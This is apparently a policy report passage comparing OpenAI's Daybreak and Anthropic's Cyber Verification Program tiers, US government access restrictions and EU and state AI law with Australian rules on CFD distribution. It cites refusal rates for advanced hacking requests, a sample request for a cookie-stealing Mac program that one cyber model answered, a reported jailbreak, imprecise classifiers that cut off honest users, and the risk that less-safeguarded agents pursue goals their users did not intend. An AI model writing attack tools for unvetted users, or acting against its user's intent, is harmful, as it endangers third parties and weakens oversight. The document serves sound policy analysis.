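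OpenAI added tiers in April and introduced the current two, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, on 10 August. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking that a patch works. Red also lets users do work that looks like an attack, such as writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw, and carrying out penetration tests, in which a security team attacks a system with the owner's permission.

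The gap between the tiers is very wide for the riskiest requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed requests for advanced hacking help, such as getting past a login or combining several exploits.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0 per cent |
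| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3 per cent |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0 per cent |

Blue makes so little difference here because OpenAI's safeguards have two layers. OpenAI trains the model to refuse some requests, and it runs separate automated checks that block others. Blue users are exempt from the checks, which helps them with everyday defensive work, but GPT-5.6 Sol still refuses most of the requests in this test. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse much less.

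One sample request was for a Mac program that gets around the system's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's cookies, which a thief could use to enter someone's accounts. The request did not mention a client or the owner's permission. GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied a method, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber refused. So once a customer has Red access, the model itself stops very little, and safety depends on whom OpenAI has admitted and what it notices them doing.

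OpenAI wrote and ran this test itself, and its post does not give the number of requests. If there were 200, the gap between ordinary access and Blue would be a single answer. The test also measures only whether a model responds, not whether the response works. On another benchmark, models had to turn a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit, and GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard limit of 300 turns. The model that Blue customers use can therefore write serious exploits, at least in a laboratory, although it refused 98 per cent of the requests in the first test. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Presumably the wording and setting of a request matter. If so, the model's own refusals are a weaker barrier than the 2.0 per cent response rate suggests.

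### Who gets into Daybreak

Individuals can apply only for Blue, according to OpenAI's help page in late November. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and own a hardware security key, a small physical device that confirms who is signing in. OpenAI also disables password sign-in on their accounts. It gave existing users until 1 October to comply. Red is now for approved businesses and other organisations, with exceptions for a few individuals. In August OpenAI described both tiers as available to approved individuals, so it appears to have tightened the rule.

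A hardware key makes an approved account harder to steal, but it doesn't show what the owner intends to do with it. An identity check is slightly more useful against misuse by the owner, because someone OpenAI can name has more to fear from an investigation.

OpenAI judges intentions largely by what applicants tell it and promise. Organisations may have to describe their security capabilities and the work they want to do. OpenAI then weighs the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. That last criterion concerns benefits to people other than the customer, which are irrelevant to a financial TMD. Applicants also make legal attestations and accept a policy against cyber abuse, which bans using even ordinary security techniques maliciously or beyond what the system's owner allowed. Criminals will still sign such a promise, but it gives OpenAI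 clear grounds for cutting them off. OpenAI does not list the documents that would satisfy its reviewers, and it warns that a commercial contract does not guarantee access.

A user's access depends on the model as well as the tier. In late November, Blue users had reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol or on Astra, OpenAI's strongest general-purpose line. Defenders with Blue access must therefore choose between a newer model with full safeguards and an older one with fewer. OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue users. Even organisations with Red access need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, and they can reach it only from approved internet addresses.

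An administrator at an approved organisation must turn Daybreak on for particular people or projects. With the newer models, users must also switch it on for each request. These steps keep the relaxed safeguards away from staff who don't need them. OpenAI acknowledges that a model with fewer safeguards may do harm through misalignment, meaning that it pursues something its user did not intend. The steps also limit this danger, which CFDs do not pose because they cannot act on their own. Because of this danger, OpenAI urges Daybreak customers to isolate security work from sensitive systems and to let an automatic reviewer examine an agent's riskier actions before they take effect.

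### Glasswing, Fable and Mythos

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. In April 2026 it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview under the name Project Glasswing, with no plans to release the model generally (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic later explained in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that this was partly to give organisations that secure critical software time to find and fix flaws before attackers obtained a comparable model. In June it admitted about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries.

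Anthropic announced that expansion in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, where it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of such a model. It was difficult to make safeguards both strong and precise. The safeguards on Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public a week later, were strong but imprecise. Axios reported that the requests they blocked went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

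Anthropic still pairs a public version with a restricted one. It confirms in *Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. CFD issuers do something similar when they offer the same contract with a leverage limit to retail clients and without one to wholesale clients.

Imprecise safeguards also catch honest users. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the German technology blogger van de Meer (2026) describes a session in September in which Opus 5.5 stopped mid-answer and Opus 4.8 took over. Van de Meer applied to the CVP the same day. Classifiers, automated programs that look for risky material, examine everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so content the user never typed can set them off.

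At that point the CVP had a single level of access and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October Anthropic replaced that level with three tiers, announced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Every tier now includes Mythos as well as Opus and Sonnet, and the tiers differ in how far Anthropic relaxes the safeguards. At OpenAI, moving up a tier also gives users access to different models.

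### The three tiers

The table gives the main rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of 2 December 2026. An API key (last row) is a code that lets a customer's software use the model.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Penetration tests, simulated attacks, writing exploits | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
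| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor sign-in; API keys replaced weekly | Also phishing-resistant sign-in, company devices, network controls and background checks | Also single sign-on and malware protection on devices |

From 15 December, Defense Access also requires phishing-resistant sign-in and no longer permits long-lived API keys. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. A company that runs a power grid does not automatically qualify for that tier, because most of its security staff need only defensive tools. Former Glasswing members, however, move into Specialized Access without a new approval for current models.

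Capping the number of users limits a risk that grows with the size of the team. Suppose each approved person has a 1 per cent chance in a given year of misusing the model or losing control of their account. The chance that this happens at least once in the year is 53 per cent (1 − 0.99⁷⁵) in a team of 75 and 22 per cent in a team of 25.

Anthropic asks organisations to vouch for some controls, such as background checks, and enforces others through software. A customer's workspace in Anthropic's developer console stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements. If a customer exceeds its limit on users, all its workspaces lose CVP access until it is back within the limit. Like the knock-out answers in a CFD questionnaire, these rules do not depend on an employee noticing the problem.

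Certain uses are off limits in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices;
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working;
- physical damage;
- extortion;
- election interference;
- any request with a stated malicious intent.

The last of these will catch only careless criminals. Most of the others describe harms a user can cause with a tool that looks innocent when requested, so Anthropic has to infer the tool's purpose from a longer pattern of use.

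### What counts as evidence

For Defense Access, Anthropic mostly checks identity. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants describe their security work but do not have to document it, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Someone with a genuine passport and a plausible account of their work could probably get access. Anthropic would then have to rely on its monitoring and the safeguards that remain in this tier.

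Red Team Access requires proof that the applicant does offensive security work. An established testing firm needs one of four things: authority to assign official identifiers to newly discovered flaws, full membership of an international association of incident response teams, a recent credit for discovering a flaw, or a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without any of these must show all of the following:

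1. a business registration at least one year old;
2. public information about its testing services;
3. at least two testers with offensive security certifications;
4. a redacted contract or test report, or a client reference, from the past 12 months.

A company's own red team must name its leader, give its approximate size and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also provide evidence of the company's security programme and the team's experience.

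Some of this evidence helps indicate intent. Public credit for finding a flaw suggests that the finder reported it instead of selling it to criminals, and a client reference shows that someone has trusted the firm with access before. Certificates mainly show skill. The requirements for smaller firms are the easiest for a criminal to meet, because a patient one could register a company, build a website and find two qualified testers.

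Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public register or with the issuer. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough, and the name on the evidence must match the applicant's. Binance's reviewers would have avoided several of their worst mistakes by following these two rules. But Binance also had a written list of acceptable documents, and its reviewers approved clients who did not meet it. Only a check of the decisions made by Anthropic's reviewers could show whether they follow Anthropic's list.

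Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. Unlimited attempts undermined Binance's quiz, but reapplying for Red Team Access achieves little without better evidence. Repeated applications are a greater risk for Defense Access, because an applicant may be able to succeed by describing the same work more convincingly.

The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also gave reasons for refusing an organisation. Anthropic considers whether it can confirm what the organisation does, whether the capabilities might leak to others, and whether a government could compel the organisation to hand over its access. It is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These criteria resemble a negative target market, except that they identify customers who might endanger others.

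### Retention, cloud platforms and resale

Companies need records to find misuse after they approve a user. Anthropic retains customers' data for 30 days by default when they use Mythos models, and it generally requires retention for the CVP. Automated systems flag suspicious activity and people review the flags. Some organisations have an exemption that lets them use the models without any retention, so Anthropic has fewer records to examine if it later suspects them of misuse. The company plans to let eligible customers store the data in cloud systems they control while automated monitoring continues. OpenAI also monitors Daybreak users, and approval does not exempt them from data retention.

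These conditions restrict the cloud platforms that act as distributors. Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from several developers, cannot yet support human review of Anthropic's safety flags, so Anthropic offers the CVP there only to organisations that already have a retention exemption. On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, customers must switch on data sharing with Anthropic for each model they use. Customers of other companies' Claude-based products, such as coding tools, can apply through those products for Defense or Red Team Access but not for Specialized Access. Anthropic thus goes further than the DDO's reporting rules by withholding the product where it cannot get the information.

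Selling on the capability is a separate matter. CVP approval covers work on the customer's own systems, and each service for outside clients needs its own approval. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds:

- **Managed service.** A security firm's staff use Claude and give the client only finished work, such as a report. Anthropic accepts applications.
- **Constrained product.** Clients use a tool built on Claude but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for defensive products if data retention is on.
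- **Unconstrained product.** Clients can, for example, write their own instructions to the model. Anthropic does not yet accept applications.

Anthropic said in August that it uses this order because someone with direct access can steer a model towards harmful uses, whereas someone who can receive only a suggested patch has far less opportunity to do so. Anthropic may never have vetted the client of a managed service, so restricting outputs partly substitutes for vetting. The restriction gives the client less flexibility, but it is also effective against people who lie about their intentions.

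OpenAI bans Daybreak customers from reselling access or building it into products for others, and directs firms that want to do so to a separate partner programme. A security firm in Anthropic's CVP breaks the programme's terms if it serves even one customer without approval. Both companies therefore keep a control that Perpetual lacked over Firstmac's mailings.

### Biology

Both companies vet biologists separately from security professionals. Approval for the CVP does not lift Anthropic's biological safeguards, and researchers who need more from Mythos 5.2 must apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI has one scheme for vetted organisations that use its general models, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, and another for GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life sciences research.

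OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of GPT-Rosalind. Discovery is for everyday scientific work, such as reviewing literature and planning experiments. Research is for work at the frontier and includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of organisations can use. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, whom it has approved for more.

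Applications must come from an organisation with a business agreement or from a laboratory at a US university, so an independent biologist has no route comparable to Daybreak Blue. In a laboratory, the principal investigator or a designated lead applies. According to OpenAI's *Request access*, the company looks for legitimate scientific research with a beneficial use. Approval covers only internal work by authorised staff.

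### How the programmes compare with the five steps

The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's cybersecurity programmes with the Australian rules. The entries for the two companies come from their published rules and announcements for applicants.

| Step | Australian DDO | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's CVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | A public TMD with a target market, distribution conditions and review triggers | Public descriptions of tiers, models and permitted work; general criteria for approval | Public descriptions of tiers and banned uses; detailed lists of evidence |
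| Checks before access | Reasonable steps, which for CFDs usually include a questionnaire | Identity, account security, intended use and legal attestations; stronger verification for Red | Identity or business registration; proof of offensive security work for Red Team Access |
| Monitoring | Complaints, sales outside the target market and customer outcomes | Monitoring of use; optional review of agents' riskier actions | Automated flags, human review and data retention, with some exemptions |
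| What prompts a review | Named triggers, set dates and other warning signs | No trigger or date given for reviewing a tier | Policy violations can end a customer's access; no trigger or date given for reviewing a tier |
| Power to overrule the company | ASIC and the courts | No outside body named | The US government takes part in Specialized Access reviews; no outside appeal named |

Checks before access are the strongest part of both programmes. Most CFD issuers accepted whatever clients entered in a form, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic verify identity, and Anthropic asks offensive teams for evidence it can trace to an outside source. Both companies can also end a customer's access immediately, while an investor who has bought an unsuitable fund may wait years to get the money out.

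Review is the weakest part. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw a customer's access at its "sole discretion" if it sees violations of its policies, but this deals with only one customer at a time. Neither company has set a public threshold, such as a number of confirmed attacks by approved users, at which it would stop admitting people to a tier and reconsider the criteria. Both companies change their rules often. Within two months, for example, Anthropic went from noting interest in constrained products to accepting applications for them. Without a stated threshold, an outsider cannot tell whether such a change follows from good results, customer demand or competition. Any threshold would also have to be clearer than the one American Express used.

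The published rules also contain no figures for applications, rejections or withdrawals, and no results from audits of reviewers' decisions. Readers could learn little from a rejection rate alone, as the Binance case showed. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 50 of them are malicious, and reviewers wrongly reject 3 per cent of the honest applicants. The overall rejection rate is 3.4 per cent if the reviewers catch 45 of the 50 malicious applicants and 3.0 per cent if they catch none.

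A better measure would be the share of approvals that an independent reviewer would reverse after seeing the same file. The number of approved customers the companies later removed for misuse would also help, as would the length of time each had access before removal. ASIC inspected CFD issuers' screening, but the rules of Daybreak and the CVP give no outside body the right to inspect theirs.

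## What governments require and researchers propose on AI access

The main AI laws of the European Union and the US states require risk assessments, safeguards and published documents, but mostly let developers choose their customers. They do not require a developer to decide which users each capability suits and keep it from everyone else. The US government went further in the summer of 2026, when it restricted who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although its published policy on the subject describes a voluntary scheme.

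### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump set out the scheme in an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could:

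- ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those trusted partners, who get the model early.

The trusted partners are the closest thing in the order to a target market. Their early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. But the order contains no criteria for choosing them and no procedure for companies the government rejects, and it creates no rights enforceable against the government. The 30 days cover only the government's own early access, and the order doesn't limit how long a model may stay with trusted partners before the public gets it.

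An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), Trump withdrew that draft on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back against Chinese ones. The firm also notes that the final order does not specify what happens to a developer that stays out. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, thought such a developer might find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner itself.

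Section 3(c) states that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Just Security argued that, even without this clause, the administration would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to create a licensing system lawfully. But the clause does not stop a department from using powers it has under other laws, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

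### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the nationality test

On 12 June Commerce sent Anthropic a confidential letter that required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered a French engineer working in California on a temporary visa as well as one in Paris. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The requirement therefore amounted to a ban, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone.

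The government's concern was hacking. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributed the decision to a report, apparently from Amazon, of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). Officials had been worried since Anthropic warned in the spring that Mythos was very good at finding software flaws. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, said Anthropic's chief executive had "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

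Even if the danger was real, nationality is weak evidence of who would cause it, because a nationality test would admit an American criminal and exclude a Canadian hospital's security team.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce used export control law, which normally concerns sending things abroad but also covers releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether letting someone use a model counts as releasing technology. The user sees the model's answers but not its parameters or code. Commerce had also previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

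Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay answers that people can also reconstruct a program's source code, with difficulty, from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to all foreign nationals. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the restriction in court on 23 June.

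Commerce relaxed the controls in two stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce's letter left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, came back first because Anthropic could confine it to a short list of approved organisations. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, which is close to the length of an ASIC interim stop order.

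By then Anthropic had updated the classifiers that block harmful hacking requests, according to GovConWire. The classifiers apply to Fable users of every nationality, so the government eventually accepted a change to the product instead of screening customers.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and its approved customers

OpenAI had planned an ordinary launch for its GPT-5.6 models, the strongest of which was Sol. Instead, on 26 June, it offered them to a small group of partners at the government's request. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), however, reported that access was limited to around 20 partners and that the government approved each one. The Decoder cited a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described approval "on a customer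 by customer basis".

OpenAI agreed to the arrangement but said that it should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others. OpenAI's test results partly supported both sides. Sol had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not built a complete working attack from them on its own. But OpenAI acknowledged that such tests cannot cover every way of using a model or combining it with other tools.

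OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, after a Commerce Department centre had tested them further. In Axios's *Scoop* (2026), a source said the administration had given a "green light". A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted." Yet a week earlier the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had written publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

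Both statements could be literally true, since Fable 5 was under an export licence requirement and GPT-5.6 was not. But OpenAI had just watched Anthropic lose a product overnight, and refusing the government's request would have been a large commercial risk.

### Who is a trusted partner?

CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported in mid-July that officials, rather than developers, had begun deciding which companies could use the latest models. The White House again said it did not approve releases.

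The voluntary framework was meant to make the process clearer. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Even so, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called membership of the trusted partner programme possibly one of the "hottest tickets" in corporate America.

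Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, reported that the White House planned to exempt cheaper open models from its vetting framework. Price and release method do not measure how well a model can hack, so this exemption has the same weakness as the one in the Bit Trade case, which depended on a product's legal form. The White House also previewed the framework to selected technology companies, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that these previews largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Exempt developers may not need to follow it, but without the text nobody can tell exactly which models are exempt.

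The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed some of what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Meanwhile, joint selection has become routine for applicants to Anthropic's Specialized Access tier.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

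Conner, a vice president at a left-leaning think tank, had already made the fullest case against the system in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the government now determines the standards, the early users and the release date, which together amount to a licence. He warns that secret rules could let an administration give its own party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse the other party. He gives no example of partisan selection, and he acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He proposes that Congress let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

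Critics on the right reached a similar conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as creating a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the order does not settle what happens if the testers and the developer still disagree after 30 days. The government may also struggle to test models well, because it has cut a third of the staff at its civilian cybersecurity agency, one of the bodies responsible for the process. Commerce also acted against Fable 5 before the new testing process could have been in place.

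The administration argues that it needed to act quickly. Commerce said after clearing Mythos 5 that it had worked to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security", and the restrictions on both companies' models ended within three weeks. A slower, more formal procedure might have left a dangerous flaw open for longer. But a regulator can act quickly and still make its criteria public. ASIC, for example, can stop sales without going to court, under a law that firms can read.

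### European and state law

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider specifies in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must give the organisations using them instructions that cover this purpose and the system's limits. Those organisations must follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. These duties do not apply yet. They concern how organisations use a system, and don't require the provider to check whether a customer is suitable before selling the system to them.

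Separate duties have applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They must tell companies that build products on their models about each model's capabilities, limitations, intended tasks and acceptable use policy. An issuer gives its distributors similar information, but distributors also report back to the issuer, and companies that build on a model have no such duty.

Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of showing compliance, has a safety and security chapter that counts offensive hacking as one of these risks. The chapter comes closest to requiring developers to match capabilities to users, because its examples of safeguards include limiting access to vetted users and widening it gradually as evidence comes in. But vetting is only one option, and a developer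 that can make the risk acceptable by training the model to refuse dangerous requests does not have to check who its users are.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish the intended uses of a new frontier model and any general restrictions on its use. The developer decides what to write, and the Act has no equivalent of the two-part test for a TMD. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. A developer whose framework promises to release a capability only to vetted users could therefore face a penalty for breaking that promise, but the Act does not require it to make one. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on published safety plans and incident reports.

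| Law or code | What it asks about users | Must the developer screen them? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Instructions that state the intended purpose | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Information for companies that build on the model | No |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Vetted access as one possible safeguard | Only if other safeguards are not enough |
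| California's frontier AI law | Published intended uses and restrictions | Only if its own framework promises it |
| New York's RAISE Act | No criteria for choosing users | No |

### A choice of three policies for developers

A think tank proposed in 2025 that developers practise "differential access", which means deciding who gets which capability so as to give defenders an advantage over attackers. Developers would choose among three policies for each capability, depending mainly on how dangerous it is.

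- **Promote access.** For low-risk capabilities, the developer makes the model widely available and may subsidise or encourage its use by defenders.
- **Manage access.** For riskier ones, it verifies customers and controls which functions each can use.
- **Deny by default.** For the most dangerous, it admits only a few defenders after strict vetting and monitors them continuously.

The developer also assesses whether each defender can use the capability securely and how much other people depend on it. These criteria often conflict. A rural hospital matters a great deal to its patients but may have nobody who can safely run a hacking model. A large security company meets both criteria, since it has the staff and protects thousands of clients. One solution is for the model's owner to simulate attacks on the hospital's behalf and give it the results. The hospital then benefits without controlling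 the model, much as it would under the managed services in Anthropic's programme.

Developers often restrict a capability after considering only how people might misuse it. This proposal would make them also consider how the restriction harms defenders. Its weakness is that developers would still judge the danger of their own products and choose their own customers, some of whom pay them large sums.

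### Tiers run by an outside body

Toh and Jain would move much of the decision about who can use which AI models to national AI safety institutes and an international standards body. They propose three tiers of access. The first, for learning, consists of deliberately limited models that anyone can use anonymously. The second, for research and development, has identity checks and monitoring that increase with the models' capability. The third contains frontier models, which only vetted organisations can use, for approved purposes.

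A system gets a score from 1 to 3 for each of capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in the field where people use it (D), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (S). The highest score sets the tier:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Suppose a developer offers schools a coding tutor that scores 1 for use, 1 for consequences and 2 for autonomy, but 3 for capability because tests show it can write serious exploits. That one score puts it in the third tier, and the developer cannot lower the tier by calling the tutor educational. By contrast, according to ASIC, an applicant had to give four bad answers to fail eToro's risk test.

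The rule is cautious and will sometimes be too strict. If each of the four scores has an independent 5 per cent chance of being too high and wrongly raising the tier, the system ends up in too high a tier 19 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). Autonomy could cause particular trouble, because Toh and Jain would push a system towards the third tier if it works for long periods with authority to act outside the conversation. Ordinary coding agents already do this, so a strict regulator might stop individual programmers from using them.

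The scheme also describes models much more precisely than users. In its mathematical version, access is a number between 0 and 1 that must not rise as a model becomes more capable, more autonomous or more consequential. This number represents how widely a model may spread, but not whether a particular user is a hospital or a criminal. For the third tier, Toh and Jain mention legitimate need, organisational responsibility and technical safeguards, but don't specify what documents would prove them. An institute would need something like Anthropic's lists of evidence before it could decide any application.

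### Who decides, and who can object

| Arrangement | Who decides | Evidence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's June letter | Commerce | The user's nationality | A lawsuit |
| Trusted partners | The developer and the government | No published criteria | None in the executive order |
| Differential access | The developer | The model's danger; the defender's security and importance to others | Whatever the developer offers |
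| Toh and Jain | An outside body sets tiers and access conditions | Safety tests, declared purpose and audits | None set out |

An outside body would have less commercial reason than a developer to admit a doubtful customer, but it might have other motives, such as avoiding blame. Many people would hear about it if the body admitted an attacker, but few would notice if it rejected a small security firm that would have found a serious flaw. A right of appeal would correct some of these mistakes, and the body could learn from its mistakes if it had to give reasons for each refusal.

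In the United States, the law may also require such a right. If courts treat AI models or their outputs as protected speech, a licensing system would probably need clear standards, prompt decisions, judicial review and a government justification for each refusal. The trusted partner programme, as published, offers none of these.

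## How limits on access are evaded

Several parties have reason to evade a limit on access. A CFD issuer may want more fees than the rules let it earn from retail clients. A client may want more leverage than the rules allow, and a broker outside the regulator's jurisdiction may be willing to supply it. Limits on AI models can fail in similar ways, through the developer and its distributors, the user, or a substitute that the developer does not control.

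### Moving customers into the less protected class

ASIC's leverage limits apply only to retail clients, so an issuer can avoid them by reclassifying a client as wholesale. ASIC made the order in October 2020, and the limits began on 29 March 2021. The table, based on ASIC's data, shows how many clients traded CFDs in each quarter.

| Quarter beginning | Retail clients | Wholesale clients | Wholesale share |
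|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 509,817 | 1,396 | 0.3 per cent |
| July 2020 | 520,867 | 1,843 | 0.4 per cent |
| October 2020 | 511,960 | 2,624 | 0.5 per cent |
| January 2021 | 505,402 | 7,938 | 1.5 per cent |
| 2023–24 average | 109,858 | 9,524 | 8.0 per cent |

The number of wholesale clients tripled in the last quarter before the limits, while the number of retail clients barely changed. The timing strongly suggests that issuers, their clients or both were trying to keep the old leverage.

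In 2023–24, 70 per cent of wholesale CFD clients lost money, compared with 68 per cent of retail clients, so the expertise the law presumes they have did not help most of them to profit. Wholesale clients were a small minority of CFD clients but accounted for 62 per cent of losing clients' total losses.

ASIC found that reclassifications from retail to wholesale in 2023–24 were significantly concentrated among five issuers, which it did not name. These firms may have pushed clients to change status, or they may be among the few large issuers that have many of the sector's clients. The share of its retail clients that each firm reclassified would be better evidence. Reclassification is lawful when the client qualifies, so none of these figures is a count of misconduct.

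The same thing happened in the European Union after ESMA limited CFD leverage in August 2018. National regulators reported to ESMA (2020) that more people were becoming professional clients, roughly the EU equivalent of wholesale clients, at their own request. Firms had prompted some of these requests. ESMA (2019) warned that CFD providers were advertising professional status to retail clients, and cited "Enjoy higher leverage as a Pro" as an example of improper wording. ESMA also treats a plain comparison of the leverage available to each class as an inducement. Even if a client meets two of the legal criteria, the firm must also assess whether the client understands the risks before accepting them as a professional.

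British firms were still using such tactics in 2025. FX News Group's *FCA warns CFDs traders of high-pressure techniques to be labelled professional clients* reported that clients who gave up retail status could also lose the separation between their money and the firm's, which protects them if the firm fails. The FCA estimated that retail protections stop nearly 400,000 people a year from risking more than their original stake. In December 2025 it proposed tighter classification rules, partly to stop firms offering incentives to "opt up", according to DLA Piper's *FCA consulting on strengthening client categorisation rules* (2026). Firms would have to review existing customers against the new standards.

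A duty on the issuer is well suited to addressing evasion through client misclassification, because the issuer chooses the classification, holds the evidence for it and earns the fees. In Australia, a client whom the firm wrongly treats as wholesale is also still legally a retail client, as Binance's clients were, so the firm is liable for failing to provide retail protections.

The nearest AI equivalent would be a developer that approves customers who may not qualify for a tier with fewer safeguards because it wants their business. A CFD client who regrets going wholesale can complain, but an AI customer loses nothing by moving up a tier and so has no reason to complain. If that customer uses the model to attack a hospital, the hospital may never learn which model was involved. Outsiders could spot a surge like the one before the CFD order if developers published the number of users in each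 tier every quarter. Developers could also adopt ESMA's ban on promoting the less protected status as a perk.

Firms break access limits by accident too. ASIC (2023) reported that seven CFD issuers had paid, or agreed to pay, A$4.3 million to more than 1,500 retail clients for exceeding the leverage limits. Some of the issuers attributed this to manual errors and a failure to test their systems properly after software updates. An AI developer could make the same mistake by applying one tier's safeguards to another tier's users.

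### Offshore affiliates and borrowed licences

A CFD group often has companies in several countries and can offer a client an account with whichever one is subject to the loosest rules. Australian issuers did this with many of their foreign clients around the time of the CFD order, and Australians could also find the offshore companies online. ASIC reports that some offshore affiliates' websites suggested that Australian regulation covered their products. Issuers have since removed such statements and blocked visitors in Australia from affiliates' sites. Blocking by location is cheap and keeps out people who would have arrived by accident, but it will not stop a determined client.

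Under EU law, a non-EU firm without EU authorisation may serve a client only at the client's "own exclusive initiative". ESMA described several ways CFD groups were undermining this rule. Some automatically redirected European visitors to a non-EU company's website, and some compared the leverage available from each company in the group. ESMA does not accept that a client took the initiative merely because they filled in a form. It recommends a pop-up that sends European visitors to the company bound by European limits.

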